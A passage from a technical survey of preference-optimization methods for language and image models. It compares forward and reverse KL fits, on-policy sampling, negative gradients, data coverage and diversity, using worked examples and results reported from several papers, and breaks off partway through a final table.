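This target differs from the one defined by the original reward. At β = 0.1, the ordinary target gives about 69% to the earlier rare response, with a reward 1 higher than all the others and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. If the other rewards don't tie, the quantile target gives it about 0.1%, because it can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of roughly 1/β. This limit protects against a reward model that wrongly gives one odd response an enormous score, but using quantiles also discards information about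 how much better an exceptional answer is. Matrenok and colleagues allow further transformations of the quantile that restore some of this information and keep Z exact.

They tested QRPO on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases passed. Starting from a supervised Llama 8B model at 20.9%, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points. REBEL, here with a fixed reference, did worse than DPO even though it used the reward differences, so the benefit Gao and colleagues found on summaries doesn't appear on every task. In chat experiments, QRPO and REBEL showed less bias toward long answers than DPO and SimPO, which first convert the rewards to preferences.

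### Noise, missing responses and long answers

The squared loss is linear in the reward apart from a term that the policy can't affect, so random reward errors average out. In the earlier example, where noise raises or lowers a reward gap of 0.2 by 0.4, softmax matching settles on too small a gap, while regression settles on the correct one. The averaging requires several noisy scores for the same response, or for responses that the network treats alike. If each response has only one score, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and β = 0.1, the target difference for a pair is typically wrong by about 1.4 nats, a factor of 4 in relative probability. QRPO adds more noise when it estimates quantiles. With 20 reference samples per prompt, a quantile near the middle has a standard error of about 0.11, or 1.1 nats at the same β. Matrenok and colleagues found that more reference samples improved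 performance.

Incomplete coverage is harder to fix. A language model gives every response some probability, so samples from the reference satisfy the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, but in practice very few pairs would contain the rare response in the QRPO example. The regret bound for REBEL reflects this. It multiplies the regression error by the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to be matched to its probability under the base distribution. Here that ratio is about 6,900.

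Multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same factor doesn't change the pairwise regression loss or the DPO loss, so the two four-response policies with equal DPO losses also have equal regression losses. Matrenok and colleagues argue that absolute targets are better because they fix each log-ratio separately. The log-ratios of y₂ under those two policies differ by 2.3 nats, so at most one of the policies can meet an absolute target for y₂. Even with absolute targets, the loss doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided among responses outside the dataset.

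Log-ratios add up over tokens, so small changes per token become large in long answers. In a 300-token answer, a change of 0.01 nats per token, or about 1% in each token's probability, changes the total by 3 nats. An unintended drift of 0.05 nats per token changes it by 15 nats. For the pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.7, a drift of that size can put the policy in the first or last row of the opening table, where the regression push is five times its starting strength and the squared error is 25 times its starting value. A few long answers can then dominate a batch, whereas DPO's push on a pair can at most double from its starting value. With β = 0.01, the same drift would be only half the required difference, but that difference would be 30 nats, a factor of about 10¹³ in relative probability.

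## What do on-policy sampling and negative gradients each contribute?

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains on responses from the current policy (on-policy sampling) and pushes down the probability of poor responses (the negative gradient). Ordinary DPO has the negative gradient but trains on a fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues compared methods with every combination of these two features.

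| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Only raises probabilities | Imitating chosen responses, best-of-N, RWR | Best-of-N, RWR |
| Also lowers probabilities | DPO, IPO | PPO, REINFORCE, on-policy DPO and IPO |

Best-of-N imitates the best of N responses. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates every response, weighted by e^(r/β). REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Like PPO, it subtracts the average reward, so below-average responses get a negative weight.

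### The test problems

The simplest problem was a bandit, in which the policy makes one choice and receives a reward for it. The prompt is one of 100 tokens, and the response is a sequence of ten, generated by a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. The reward is known exactly and is the average of the ten tokens' scores. Under the reward R₁, the score peaks at token 70, which the reference rarely generates. Under R₂, it peaks at token 20, close to the tokens the reference generates most often. By the paper's formulas, the reference generates tokens within ten places of the R₂ peak about seven times as often as tokens within ten places of the R₁ peak.

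Three further tasks used Pythia-1.4B and a reward model trained on preference pairs. In Min Length, shorter responses are better. In Mode Length, the best responses are closest to the dataset's average length of 203 tokens. Skew Length also rewards short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data are cut short, so the data differ from the reference model's outputs.

The full-scale tests used AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B and UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B. In both, a separate reward model stood in for human judgment.

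| Task | Fresh samples | Negative gradient on fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, R₁ | Helped | Helped |
| Bandit, R₂ | Helped less | Helped less |
| Min Length | Helped | Helped |
| Mode Length | Little effect | Little effect |
| Skew Length | Helped, with larger gaps | Helped |
| AlpacaFarm | Helped | Helped |
| UltraFeedback | Not tested | Helped |

On-policy sampling and negative gradients mattered most when the reference policy rarely generated the best responses. When it already assigned high probability to good responses, plain imitation did about as well as methods with these features.

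### Fresh samples

Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were by changing the batch size. They drew a batch of responses from the policy, trained on it once in small portions, and then drew another, so the last portions of a larger batch came from an older policy. On Min Length, PPO shortened its responses faster with batches of 64 or 128 than with 192 or 256. On Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference.

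A simplified version of the bandit suggests why fresh samples matter when the peak is far from the reference. Suppose each response has ten tokens, each token from the reference independently has a 4% chance of being good, and the policy learns its rate of good tokens from the best of ten responses. That best response has about 1.5 good tokens on average, so the policy's rate rises to 15%. If training continues on the reference's samples, the rate stays at 15%. If the policy draws new samples instead, the best of ten has about 3.4 good tokens, and the rate rises to 34%. Repeating this can move the policy toward responses with ten good tokens, which the reference would almost never write.

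Reusing each batch for several updates also makes the data older, but it did less harm. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N improved with two updates but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance to its clipping rule, which ignores samples whose probability has changed too much since they were sampled.

### Negative gradients on fixed data

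A contrastive loss can move the policy beyond its data, while imitation can only make the policy resemble that data. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three responses and two adjustable weights. The score of y₁ is the first weight, that of y₃ is the second, and that of y₂ is the average of the two. Both weights start at 1, so each response has probability 1/3.

Suppose the data contain only comparisons in which y₂ beat y₃. Imitating y₂ achieves nothing, because no weights can give it a probability above 1/3. DPO raises the first weight and lowers the second. When they reach 2 and 0, the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The chosen response, y₂, has become less likely, and only y₁, which never appeared in the data, has become more likely. This outcome is good if y₁ is the best response but bad if it is the worst.

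The offline bandit results are consistent with this. IPO found better policies than best-of-N and RWR, and also moved further from the reference. Adding an explicit push against the losing responses brought best-of-N to about IPO's level. But in a simpler bandit with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO under R₂. Extrapolation helps less when imitation can already reach the good responses.

Dataset size also affected which responses gained probability. In the bandit, IPO made the chosen responses more likely when there were few prompts, but with more prompts it made them less likely and responses outside the data more likely.

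### Both together

Tajwar and colleagues combined on-policy sampling with negative gradients by sampling several responses from the current policy, ranking them with the reward model, and applying DPO or IPO to the resulting pairs. The table shows the final results and the hours each method took. On the length tasks, the best possible score is zero tokens.

| Method | Bandit R₁, reward | Min Length, tokens | Hours | Skew Length, tokens | Hours |
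|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 7.3 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

On-policy DPO or IPO was best or tied for best in every setting. The separate contributions of on-policy sampling and the negative gradient were less consistent. In the bandit, on-policy RWR beat offline IPO, so on-policy sampling helped more than the negative gradient there. On the length tasks, offline DPO had better averages than both PPO and RWR. Some of these averages are imprecise, with a reported spread of 14.0 tokens for offline DPO on Skew Length and 25.4 for PPO on Min Length.

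On fresh samples, unlike on fixed data, the negative gradient mostly makes the update less noisy. Suppose two responses are sampled from the policy and labeled winner and loser. Since ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, pushing away from the loser has the same average effect as pushing toward the winner, as long as every pair has the same weight, as it does when DPO training starts. Likewise, subtracting a constant from every reward in REINFORCE leaves the average update unchanged. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture a similar role for the negative gradient, but leave a formal account to future work.

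SPIN treats human-written responses as winners and the policy's own samples as losers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, with a linear loss, SPIN's average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. Penalizing fresh samples therefore changes the direction of the average update only if some samples are penalized more than others.

These experiments provide little evidence about mass-covering. The bandit and two of the length tasks each have a single best response (token 70 repeated ten times in the bandit, an empty text in the length tasks), so their results show how quickly a method reaches one peak. Mode Length has many equally good responses, but the experiments measure length and reward there, not variety.

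### Which direction of KL moves probability faster?

In their single-step comparison of forward and reverse KL, Tajwar and colleagues give every response its own score. For a step of size η, the log-probability of response y changes, up to a constant shared by all responses, by

forward: η·(π*(y) − π_θ(y)),

reverse: η·π_θ(y)·[ log(π*(y)/π_θ(y)) + KL(π_θ ‖ π*) ].

Their theorem describes three situations in which the reverse step acts more unevenly. The table illustrates them, along with two in which the reverse step is slower. Each row shows the change in log(π_θ(y₁)/π_θ(y₂)) for η = 1, with a third response holding the remaining probability.

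| Policy on y₁, y₂ | Target on y₁, y₂ | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10, 0.01 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.01 | +0.59 | +0.41 |
| 0.001, 0.001 | 0.60, 0.01 | +0.59 | +0.004 |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.24 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.02, 0.02 | −0.30 | −0.63 |

When two responses are equally likely under the policy but not under the target, the reverse step separates them faster only if the policy's probability exceeds

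(π*(y₁) − π*(y₂)) / log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)),

which lies between the two target probabilities. This holds in the top row but not in the next two.

The fourth row is the case mentioned earlier, in which a reverse-KL step favors the more common of two equally good responses. The forward step instead favors y₂, which is further below its target probability. In the last row, both responses are far too likely, and the reverse step lowers the more common one more.

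The comparison of speeds depends on using the same η for both losses. Multiplying either loss by a positive constant would change the relative speeds but not the opposite signs in the fourth row.

Tajwar and colleagues present this analysis as support for their experiments, but it fits only some of them. Fresh samples and negative gradients helped most when the reference policy rarely produced the best responses, which is the case in the third row, where an exact reverse-KL step barely changes the policy. Gradual improvement through intermediate responses, as in the simplified bandit, explains those gains better. It requires a network that generalizes across responses, whereas the theorem gives each response a separate score.

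### Old samples and the reverse KL

EXO can penalize a bad response only if it appears among the candidates sampled from the reference policy. If the sample misses bad responses, the resulting error can be large.

Suppose all responses have equal reward, so the target is the reference itself, but training has mistakenly put half the policy's probability on one response that the reference generates once in 10,000 samples. The other half is spread in proportion to the reference. The true reverse KL is 3.9 nats. Only about one in 1,250 sets of eight reference responses contains that response. In all the other sets, the policy's normalized probabilities match the target's exactly, so EXO's loss is zero. Averaged over all sets, the estimate is about 0.002 nats. If the responses were sampled from the policy instead, about half of them would be that response, which would reveal the problem.

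The number of reference samples needed grows roughly like e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the policy from the reference. For example, if the policy equals the reference restricted to a small set of responses with reference probability ε, the divergence is log(1/ε), and it takes about 1/ε, or e^KL, samples to find one member of the set. At 10 nats, that is about 22,000 samples.

This rule can be too optimistic. In the example of the problem response, it suggests about 50 samples, but seeing the response once takes 10,000. *The Importance of Online Data* notes that a response's probability can grow by a factor of about e^(KL/π_θ(y)). A response with 10% probability under the policy could be 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, even though the policy's KL from the reference is only 1 nat.

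Trained models are often much further away than 10 nats. In the same paper's summarization experiments, the final divergences ranged from 27 to 69 nats, and even at 27 nats the rule requires about 5 × 10¹¹ samples per prompt. Far fewer samples are needed when they come from a very recent policy. If the policy has moved by 0.1 nats since generating them, e^KL is only about 1.1, which helps explain why PPO can take several updates on each batch.

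### What the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* turns this into a comparison of guarantees. Global coverage means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than C_glo times as likely as the reference does. Local coverage requires such a limit, C_loc, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so C_loc is never larger than C_glo.

Let ε be the mean squared error of the reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) on responses from the reference. The shortfall in J is at most of order C_glo·√ε for DPO and C_loc·√ε for RLHF. RLHF has the smaller constant because its reward model has bounded outputs, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded. If rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the policy that maximizes J stays within 2R′/β nats of the reference, which is 20 nats for R′ = 1 and β = 0.1.

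The paper shows what can go wrong using an example with three responses, only two of which the reference produces. Suppose a policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on those two. At β = 0.1, each has e^(−0.1), or 90%, of its correct probability, and the missing 10% goes to the third response. Since the reference never produces that response, the KL penalty is infinite and J is −∞. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite, though possibly very large. DPO training might also never produce such a policy, as with the paper's earlier example of one overrated response. RLHF's advantage is limited too, because although C_loc is finite, the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be.

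The paper tests whether fresh samples help keep the policy close to π_ref. Its method, HyPO, adds a penalty λ·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) to DPO on fixed pairs. The penalty is estimated from the policy's own responses, which need no labels or rewards. The table shows summarization results averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
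| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

Fresh samples are therefore useful even without new judgments, although HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO.

There is also some evidence that HyPO preserves existing skills better than DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.10 on MT-bench before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. But neither method caused much forgetting on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the average was 65.1 before training, 65.3 after DPO and 65.5 after HyPO. Both methods updated only the last four layers, which limited how much the model could forget.

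### Likelihood, distillation and reverse KL under one assumption

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) compares three ways of learning from the same preference data. It assumes that an ideal policy π° generates the preferences directly:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = π°(y₁|x)^γ / ( π°(y₁|x)^γ + π°(y₂|x)^γ ).

Unlike the reward-tilted target, this ideal does not depend on the reference. In terms of rewards, π° is proportional to e^(r/γ), which is the tilted target when the reference is uniform and β = γ.

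Preference maximum likelihood fits the policy to the preference labels using the DPO loss without its reference terms. Preference distillation first trains a reward model, then trains the policy to match the reward model's preference probabilities on pairs of responses. The reverse-KL method uses reinforcement learning to maximize the reward model's score plus γ times the policy's entropy. In practice, each method also penalizes moving away from the reference policy, but the analysis omits this penalty.

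The paper bounds the forward KL, KL(π° ‖ π_θ), for all three after training on n comparisons. Let P and Q be the logarithms of the number of candidate policies and candidate reward models, and let C_P and C_Q measure how well the data cover each class. Up to constants, the bounds are

| Method | Bound on KL(π° ‖ π_θ) |
|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | C_P·P / (γ²n) |
| Preference distillation | C_P·P / (γ²n) |
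| Reverse KL | P/n + C_Q·Q / (γ²n) |

All the bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, but reverse KL can have a much smaller constant. With γ = 0.5, P = 1,000, Q = 100, C_P = 100 and C_Q = 10, the bounds are 400,000/n for the other two methods and 5,000/n for reverse KL. If the reward models are as numerous and as hard to cover as the policies, the reverse-KL bound becomes 401,000/n and reverse KL has no advantage. So the benefit comes from having a simpler class of reward models. Distillation benefits less from the same reward model because it fits the policy on a fixed set of pairs, although its bound improves if those pairs come from a stronger model.

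The theory assumes that the candidate policies include π° and that training finds the exact minimum. Under those conditions the two directions of KL have the same solution, so the theory doesn't show which errors a limited policy makes. The hidden constants also grow exponentially with the range of log-probabilities, which is wide for long responses. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is better, since the larger bound may be loose.

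The experimental results don't follow the pattern in the bounds. On summaries with Pythia-2.8B, the win rates were 47.3% for DPO, 49.1% for preference maximum likelihood, 72.0% for RLHF, 73.0% for reverse KL and 73.8% for distillation. Distillation did about as well as reverse KL and much better than maximum likelihood. The maximum-likelihood method also drew fresh samples for its KL penalty, but without rewards it scored only 1.8 points above DPO, so the reward model made the difference in this test.

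### Why does online training do better?

The advantage of online methods is puzzling because their reward model usually learns from the same preferences as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people prefer.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO. They trained T5 models on four public datasets, using either the original pairs (offline) or fresh pairs labeled by a preference model (online). Online training generally gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best result was higher on every dataset. Tuning can't explain the gap, because they swept over settings for offline training but used one fixed setting for online training. A second preference model judged the responses, and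 they caution that they didn't test state-of-the-art models.

They then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the greater variety of online data nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained it. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast pairs. Offline data became more useful, however, when the responses resembled those of the starting policy. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones.

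The result on variety does not contradict the coverage theory, because the two use "coverage" differently. Tang and colleagues asked whether a wider range of responses helps, while the theory concerns whether the data include the responses that the trained policy will write. The benefit of data close to the starting policy fits the theory well.

RLHF fits a reward model to the data by forward KL, then fits a policy to that reward model by reverse KL. Swamy and colleagues start by proving that this gives the same result as fitting the policy to the preferences directly, provided that every reward model corresponds to exactly one available policy and vice versa, and that both steps find their exact optimum. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the available policies include the optimum. The equivalence holds for any amount of data and any coverage.

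The equivalence doesn't conflict with the guarantees that favor RLHF, because those guarantees apply where its main assumption fails. *The Importance of Online Data* assumes bounded rewards for RLHF and unbounded ones for DPO, and *Beyond RLHF* requires fewer reward models than policies. In both cases, RLHF does better because its reward model rules out some policies that DPO could choose.

Swamy and colleagues propose that something like this happens even when the two networks have the same architecture. On many tasks, recognizing a good response is simpler than writing one. Training might therefore find a good reward model from limited data. Reinforcement learning would then only have to search among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. They report evidence that better regularization, easier optimization from fresh samples, and broader training data for the reward model are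 not sufficient explanations, but don't claim to have ruled them out.

Their proposal would explain why adding a reward model helped much more than adding unlabeled samples in the summarization tests. It is harder to judge the proposal against the finding that offline policies are better classifiers, because that finding compares two kinds of policy, while the proposal concerns how well the reward model scores responses that neither dataset contains.

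Optimization may still account for part of the gap, since the equivalence compares exact optima. In the bandit, fresh samples helped even though the reward was known perfectly, so a simpler reward model can't have been the cause there.

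## How do reward and diversity change with the direction of the fit?

A policy that answers every prompt well but always in the same way can earn a high average reward with very little diversity. In theory, when the policy can't match its target, this outcome is more likely after a reverse-KL fit than after a forward-KL fit. Testing this prediction requires a measure of diversity, but the common measures can also rise because a model makes more mistakes.

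### Measuring diversity

Entropy is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy always gives the same response and log N if it chooses evenly among N responses. Counting the distinct responses in a sample is simpler, but two wordings of the same idea count as different. Measures of semantic spread avoid this by using another network to turn each response into a vector and averaging the distances between vectors. In mathematics and programming, researchers often use Pass@k, which measures diversity only indirectly.

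The two-token example, in which 00 and 11 are good answers and 01 and 10 are bad ones, shows how these measures can disagree.

| | Target | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| Distinct answers in 8 samples, on average | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Distinct good answers in 8 samples, on average | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Pass@1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Pass@8 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

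The forward fit has more entropy and more distinct answers than the target, but only because half its answers are bad. If we count only good answers, the target is the most diverse, and the reverse fit has lost one good answer. Pass@8 is nearly the same for all three policies because it requires only one good answer in eight samples.

Pass@k is a better measure of diversity when it is computed over many problems. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in 40% of its attempts. The first model has the higher Pass@1, but its Pass@16 is still 60%, while the second model's is above 99.9%. But random guessing on four-option questions also gives a Pass@16 of 99%, so the measure is useful only where guesses rarely succeed.

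### Changing the fit in image models

Much of the recent work on the direction of the fit concerns diffusion models and the closely related flow models, which generate images. Three methods for training these models on preferences or rewards are each presented as using a particular direction of KL.

| Method | Direction claimed | Main comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | Reverse | Diffusion-DPO | Best PickScore in every case |
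| FlowCPO | Forward | FlowDPO | GenEval 0.84 against 0.81, OCR 0.87 against 0.74 |
| TMPO | Forward | Flow-GRPO and other reinforcement learning methods | Diversity 9.1% higher on average, best GenEval and PickScore |

PickScore predicts which image people would prefer, GenEval checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, and the OCR score measures how accurately the image renders text.

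Divergence minimization preference optimization (DMPO) is the reverse-KL method that Li, Xu and colleagues tested on two-dimensional points. It applies EXO's pairwise loss to single denoising steps. They report that it matched or beat existing methods on text-to-image generation and editing, in both automatic and human evaluations. They also report that DMPO made the models' outputs more diverse, although mode-seeking would be expected to reduce diversity.

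Their derivation doesn't resolve this, because it connects the loss to a reverse KL over whole images only if the loss is convex in the margin. The step from whole images to single denoising steps requires that convexity. With a smoothing of 0.01, the loss is convex only for margins between about −0.4 and 5.6, so the derivation doesn't cover pairs that the model clearly misranks. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that training stays inside this range, since margins start near zero and then rise.

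FlowCPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected images. It fits a blend of the current model and a slowly updated older copy to the preferred images, and a mirror image of that blend to the rejected ones. When the reference model had generated the pairs, FlowCPO beat FlowDPO on both scores in the table. With pairs from other sources, FlowCPO had the best GenEval score, but fine-tuning on the preferred images alone did better on several reward measures. GenEval and OCR measure accuracy, so these gains don't show whether the images became more or less varied.

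DMPO and FlowCPO both improved on a version of DPO, but the two papers give that baseline opposite labels. Li, Xu and colleagues call Diffusion-DPO a forward-KL method and replace it with DMPO, which uses reverse KL. *FlowCPO* classifies FlowDPO, the corresponding method for flow models, as implicit reverse KL and replaces it with a forward-KL method. The two results therefore can't both be read as evidence about the effect of the fit's direction.

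FlowCPO also differs from FlowDPO in its loss and its target, not only in the direction of the fit. The simplified FlowDPO loss subtracts the error on rejected images and can fall without limit, whereas the FlowCPO loss adds two errors that can't be negative, which may make training more stable. FlowCPO's theoretical target for preferred images is π_ref multiplied by a sigmoid of the reward, which levels off for high rewards. With the sigmoid σ(10r), images with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 get weights within 1% of each other, while under e^(10r) the weights differ by a factor of 148. FlowCPO could therefore produce more varied images than a method that fits π*, even if both used forward KL.

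Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, measured diversity directly. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, on object composition, text rendering and human preference, and generated ten images per prompt for evaluation. One of their two diversity measures is

LGMD = average over pairs of log(‖v_i − v_j‖/√D),

where v_i is a compressed representation of image i with D numbers. A near-duplicate pair lowers this average sharply, which helps detect collapse. But failed images can also be far apart, and a percentage change in a logarithm depends on the unit of distance, so a figure like 9.1% is hard to interpret. The high GenEval and PickScore results make it less likely that the extra diversity was mainly errors.

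It is doubtful that a forward fit produced the diversity. For each prompt, TMPO generates a group of 27 images and weights the update for image i by

A_i = log q_i − log p_i,

where q_i is the image's share of e^(R/β) within the group, R is its reward, and p_i is its share of the policy's probability. Li, Zhu and colleagues prove that Σ q_i·A_i is the forward divergence KL(q ‖ p), and infer that TMPO is mass-covering. But the training loss gives every sampled image the same weight 1/K, and the samples come from the policy. With large groups of independent samples, and before clipping has an effect, the average update therefore follows the reverse-KL gradient, as it does for regression on fresh samples. An image with a target share of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.001 gets a large A_i of about 6.2, but it appears in only one sample per thousand, so the average push is about 0.006. *Beyond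 Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a similar point about FlowRL, which also aims to match a reward distribution but still minimizes a reverse KL.

TMPO's target explains its diversity better than the direction of its fit does. The target is proportional to e^(R/β) and leaves out the reference policy, so two images with the same reward should be equally likely even if the original model almost never produced one of them. In a small simulation, TMPO covered every high-reward cluster, while GRPO collapsed to one even with a KL penalty. GRPO had a different target, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the fit's direction.

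### Changing the fit in language models

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, include a comparison in which forward and reverse fits share a target. In each training round, the target is

π* ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · e^(A/β),

where π₀ is the initial model, π_t is the policy at the start of the round, and A is a response's reward minus the average for its prompt. Their main method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), samples responses from π_t and imitates each with weight (π₀/π_t)^α·e^(A/β). This is a forward-KL fit. A variant called DAO instead applies a policy gradient to the corresponding regularized reward, which is a reverse-KL fit.

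On summarization and helpful dialogue, DAR trained steadily and reached higher rewards than DAO, whose reward collapsed. This is surprising because DAO's reverse fit optimizes the regularized reward directly. But DAR capped its weights at 20 and DAO did not, so the collapse may be due more to unstable updates than to the direction of KL. The comparison measured reward but not diversity.

DAR also did well against standard methods. Starting from Qwen2-7B, it beat the supervised model in 92.4% of comparisons, averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, while GRPO beat it in 85.2%. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarization, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%.

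The comparison of listwise policy optimization in both directions remains more informative about diversity, and the forward version usually had the higher Pass@k. Dymetman also cites experiments with α-divergences, a family that includes forward and reverse KL, in which moving closer to forward KL increased diversity but lowered precision.

There is less evidence on DPO, EXO and NCA. Kim and colleagues compared DPO and EXO on both quality and diversity, and found similar win rates but lower entropy for EXO. They did not include NCA in that comparison. Chen, He and colleagues compared benchmark scores, human judgments and likelihoods in their NCA experiments, but these don't measure how many different good answers a model can give. It is therefore unclear whether keeping the probability of chosen responses from falling makes NCA's answers more or less varied than DPO's.

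### Changing a penalty

Other experiments reverse a KL penalty against the reference or a previous policy, which changes the target. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, with rewards 0.5 apart. At β = 0.1, the usual penalty KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) makes the better response about 148 times as likely as the other, while the forward penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) makes it only about 10 times as likely. At β = 0.01, the factors are about 5 × 10²¹ and 100. At the same β, the forward penalty therefore makes the target more varied but also gives bad answers more probability.

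He and colleagues' baseline, Dual-PPO, has two reverse-KL penalties, one against π₀ and one against the previous policy, π_t. They tested a variant that keeps the first and replaces the second with the forward KL, KL(π_t ‖ π_θ). They trained Qwen2-7B on helpful dialogue with three random seeds, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored the responses from 1 to 10. Dual-PPO reached 9.52, compared with 9.07 for ordinary PPO. The forward variant's learning curves were steadier but ended lower. They conclude that mass-covering made the policy too conservative to find better responses.

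If their code followed the printed formula for the forward penalty, the experiment did not test a forward-KL penalty, which casts doubt on this conclusion. The formula subtracts (π_t/π_θ)·log(π_t/π_θ) from the reward, and PPO then treats the result as fixed. Suppose π_t gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the policy has moved to 0.6 and 0.4. The subtracted amounts are −0.15 and +0.28, so the first response gets a bonus and its probability moves further from 0.5. The reverse penalty subtracts +0.18 and −0.22, which pulls the policy back. The correct forward gradient has another term because the penalty changes with the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives this term for a general family of penalties.

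*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also compares the two directions, but against a fixed reference, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The table gives Pass@16 in percent on six tests. The baseline in the third and fourth rows is an average penalty, subtracted to make the updates less one-sided.

| Penalty | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Olympiad-Bench | Minerva-Math | Average |
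|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Reverse | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Forward with baseline | 75.2 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 72.7 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Reverse with baseline | 68.3 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 49.5 |

Without the baseline, the reverse penalty leads on five of the six tests, by 4.6 points on average. Subtracting the baseline, which is meant only to improve the estimate, reduces the lead to 1.5 points. The paper's standard deviations come from resampling the answers, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the model were trained again. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

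The paper suggests that the forward penalty kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. If so, much of the extra variety was probably in wrong answers, since a wider range of correct approaches would normally raise Pass@16.

The way an algorithm applies the penalty can matter more than its direction. GRPO usually adds the reverse-KL penalty to the loss one token at a time, which leaves out how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. The paper's method includes this effect. This raised average Pass@16 from 61.8% to 72.6% on a 30-billion-parameter model, with higher final entropy, but lowered it from 68.3% to 66.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model.

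*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about direction. In its reasoning experiments, a forward-KL penalty against the reference led to several styles of solution, while a reverse-KL penalty led to only one and did even worse outside the training domain. The paper compares the forward penalty to an "anchor dataset" of reference responses that the model keeps rehearsing. Rehearsal can preserve an answer that the policy has stopped writing. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the penalty comes from the policy's own samples, so it can't make such an answer more likely until the policy produces it again. This difference may be one reason the papers disagree.

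### When the target has little diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common targets leave little diversity to preserve, whether the fit uses forward or reverse KL. In the example with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 0.5 apart, π* gives them probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% at β = 0.1. About half the time, 100 samples from π* would not include the lower-reward response, even if most people would consider it a good answer.

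*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that KL regularization prevents mode collapse because the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The probabilities are indeed nonzero, but some can be too small to matter in practice.

Iterated methods can have sharper targets than you would expect from their settings. If DAR had no cap on weights and ran until its policy stopped changing, the final policy would be proportional to π₀·e^(A/(αβ)). Its main experiments use α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 by default, which makes the effective β 0.005. A difference of 0.5 in normalized reward between two responses would multiply the odds between them by e^100. Training stops long before this, so the amount of training also affects how much diversity remains.

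Increasing β makes the target broader but also leaves more probability on bad responses. At β = 0.5, the two responses in the example have odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 148 to 1.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows how much this trade-off depends on the task. In experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it compares penalties of different strengths with replay, which repeatedly trains on correct solutions found earlier. The table gives the results for the strongest penalty, 0.3.

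| Task | Method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
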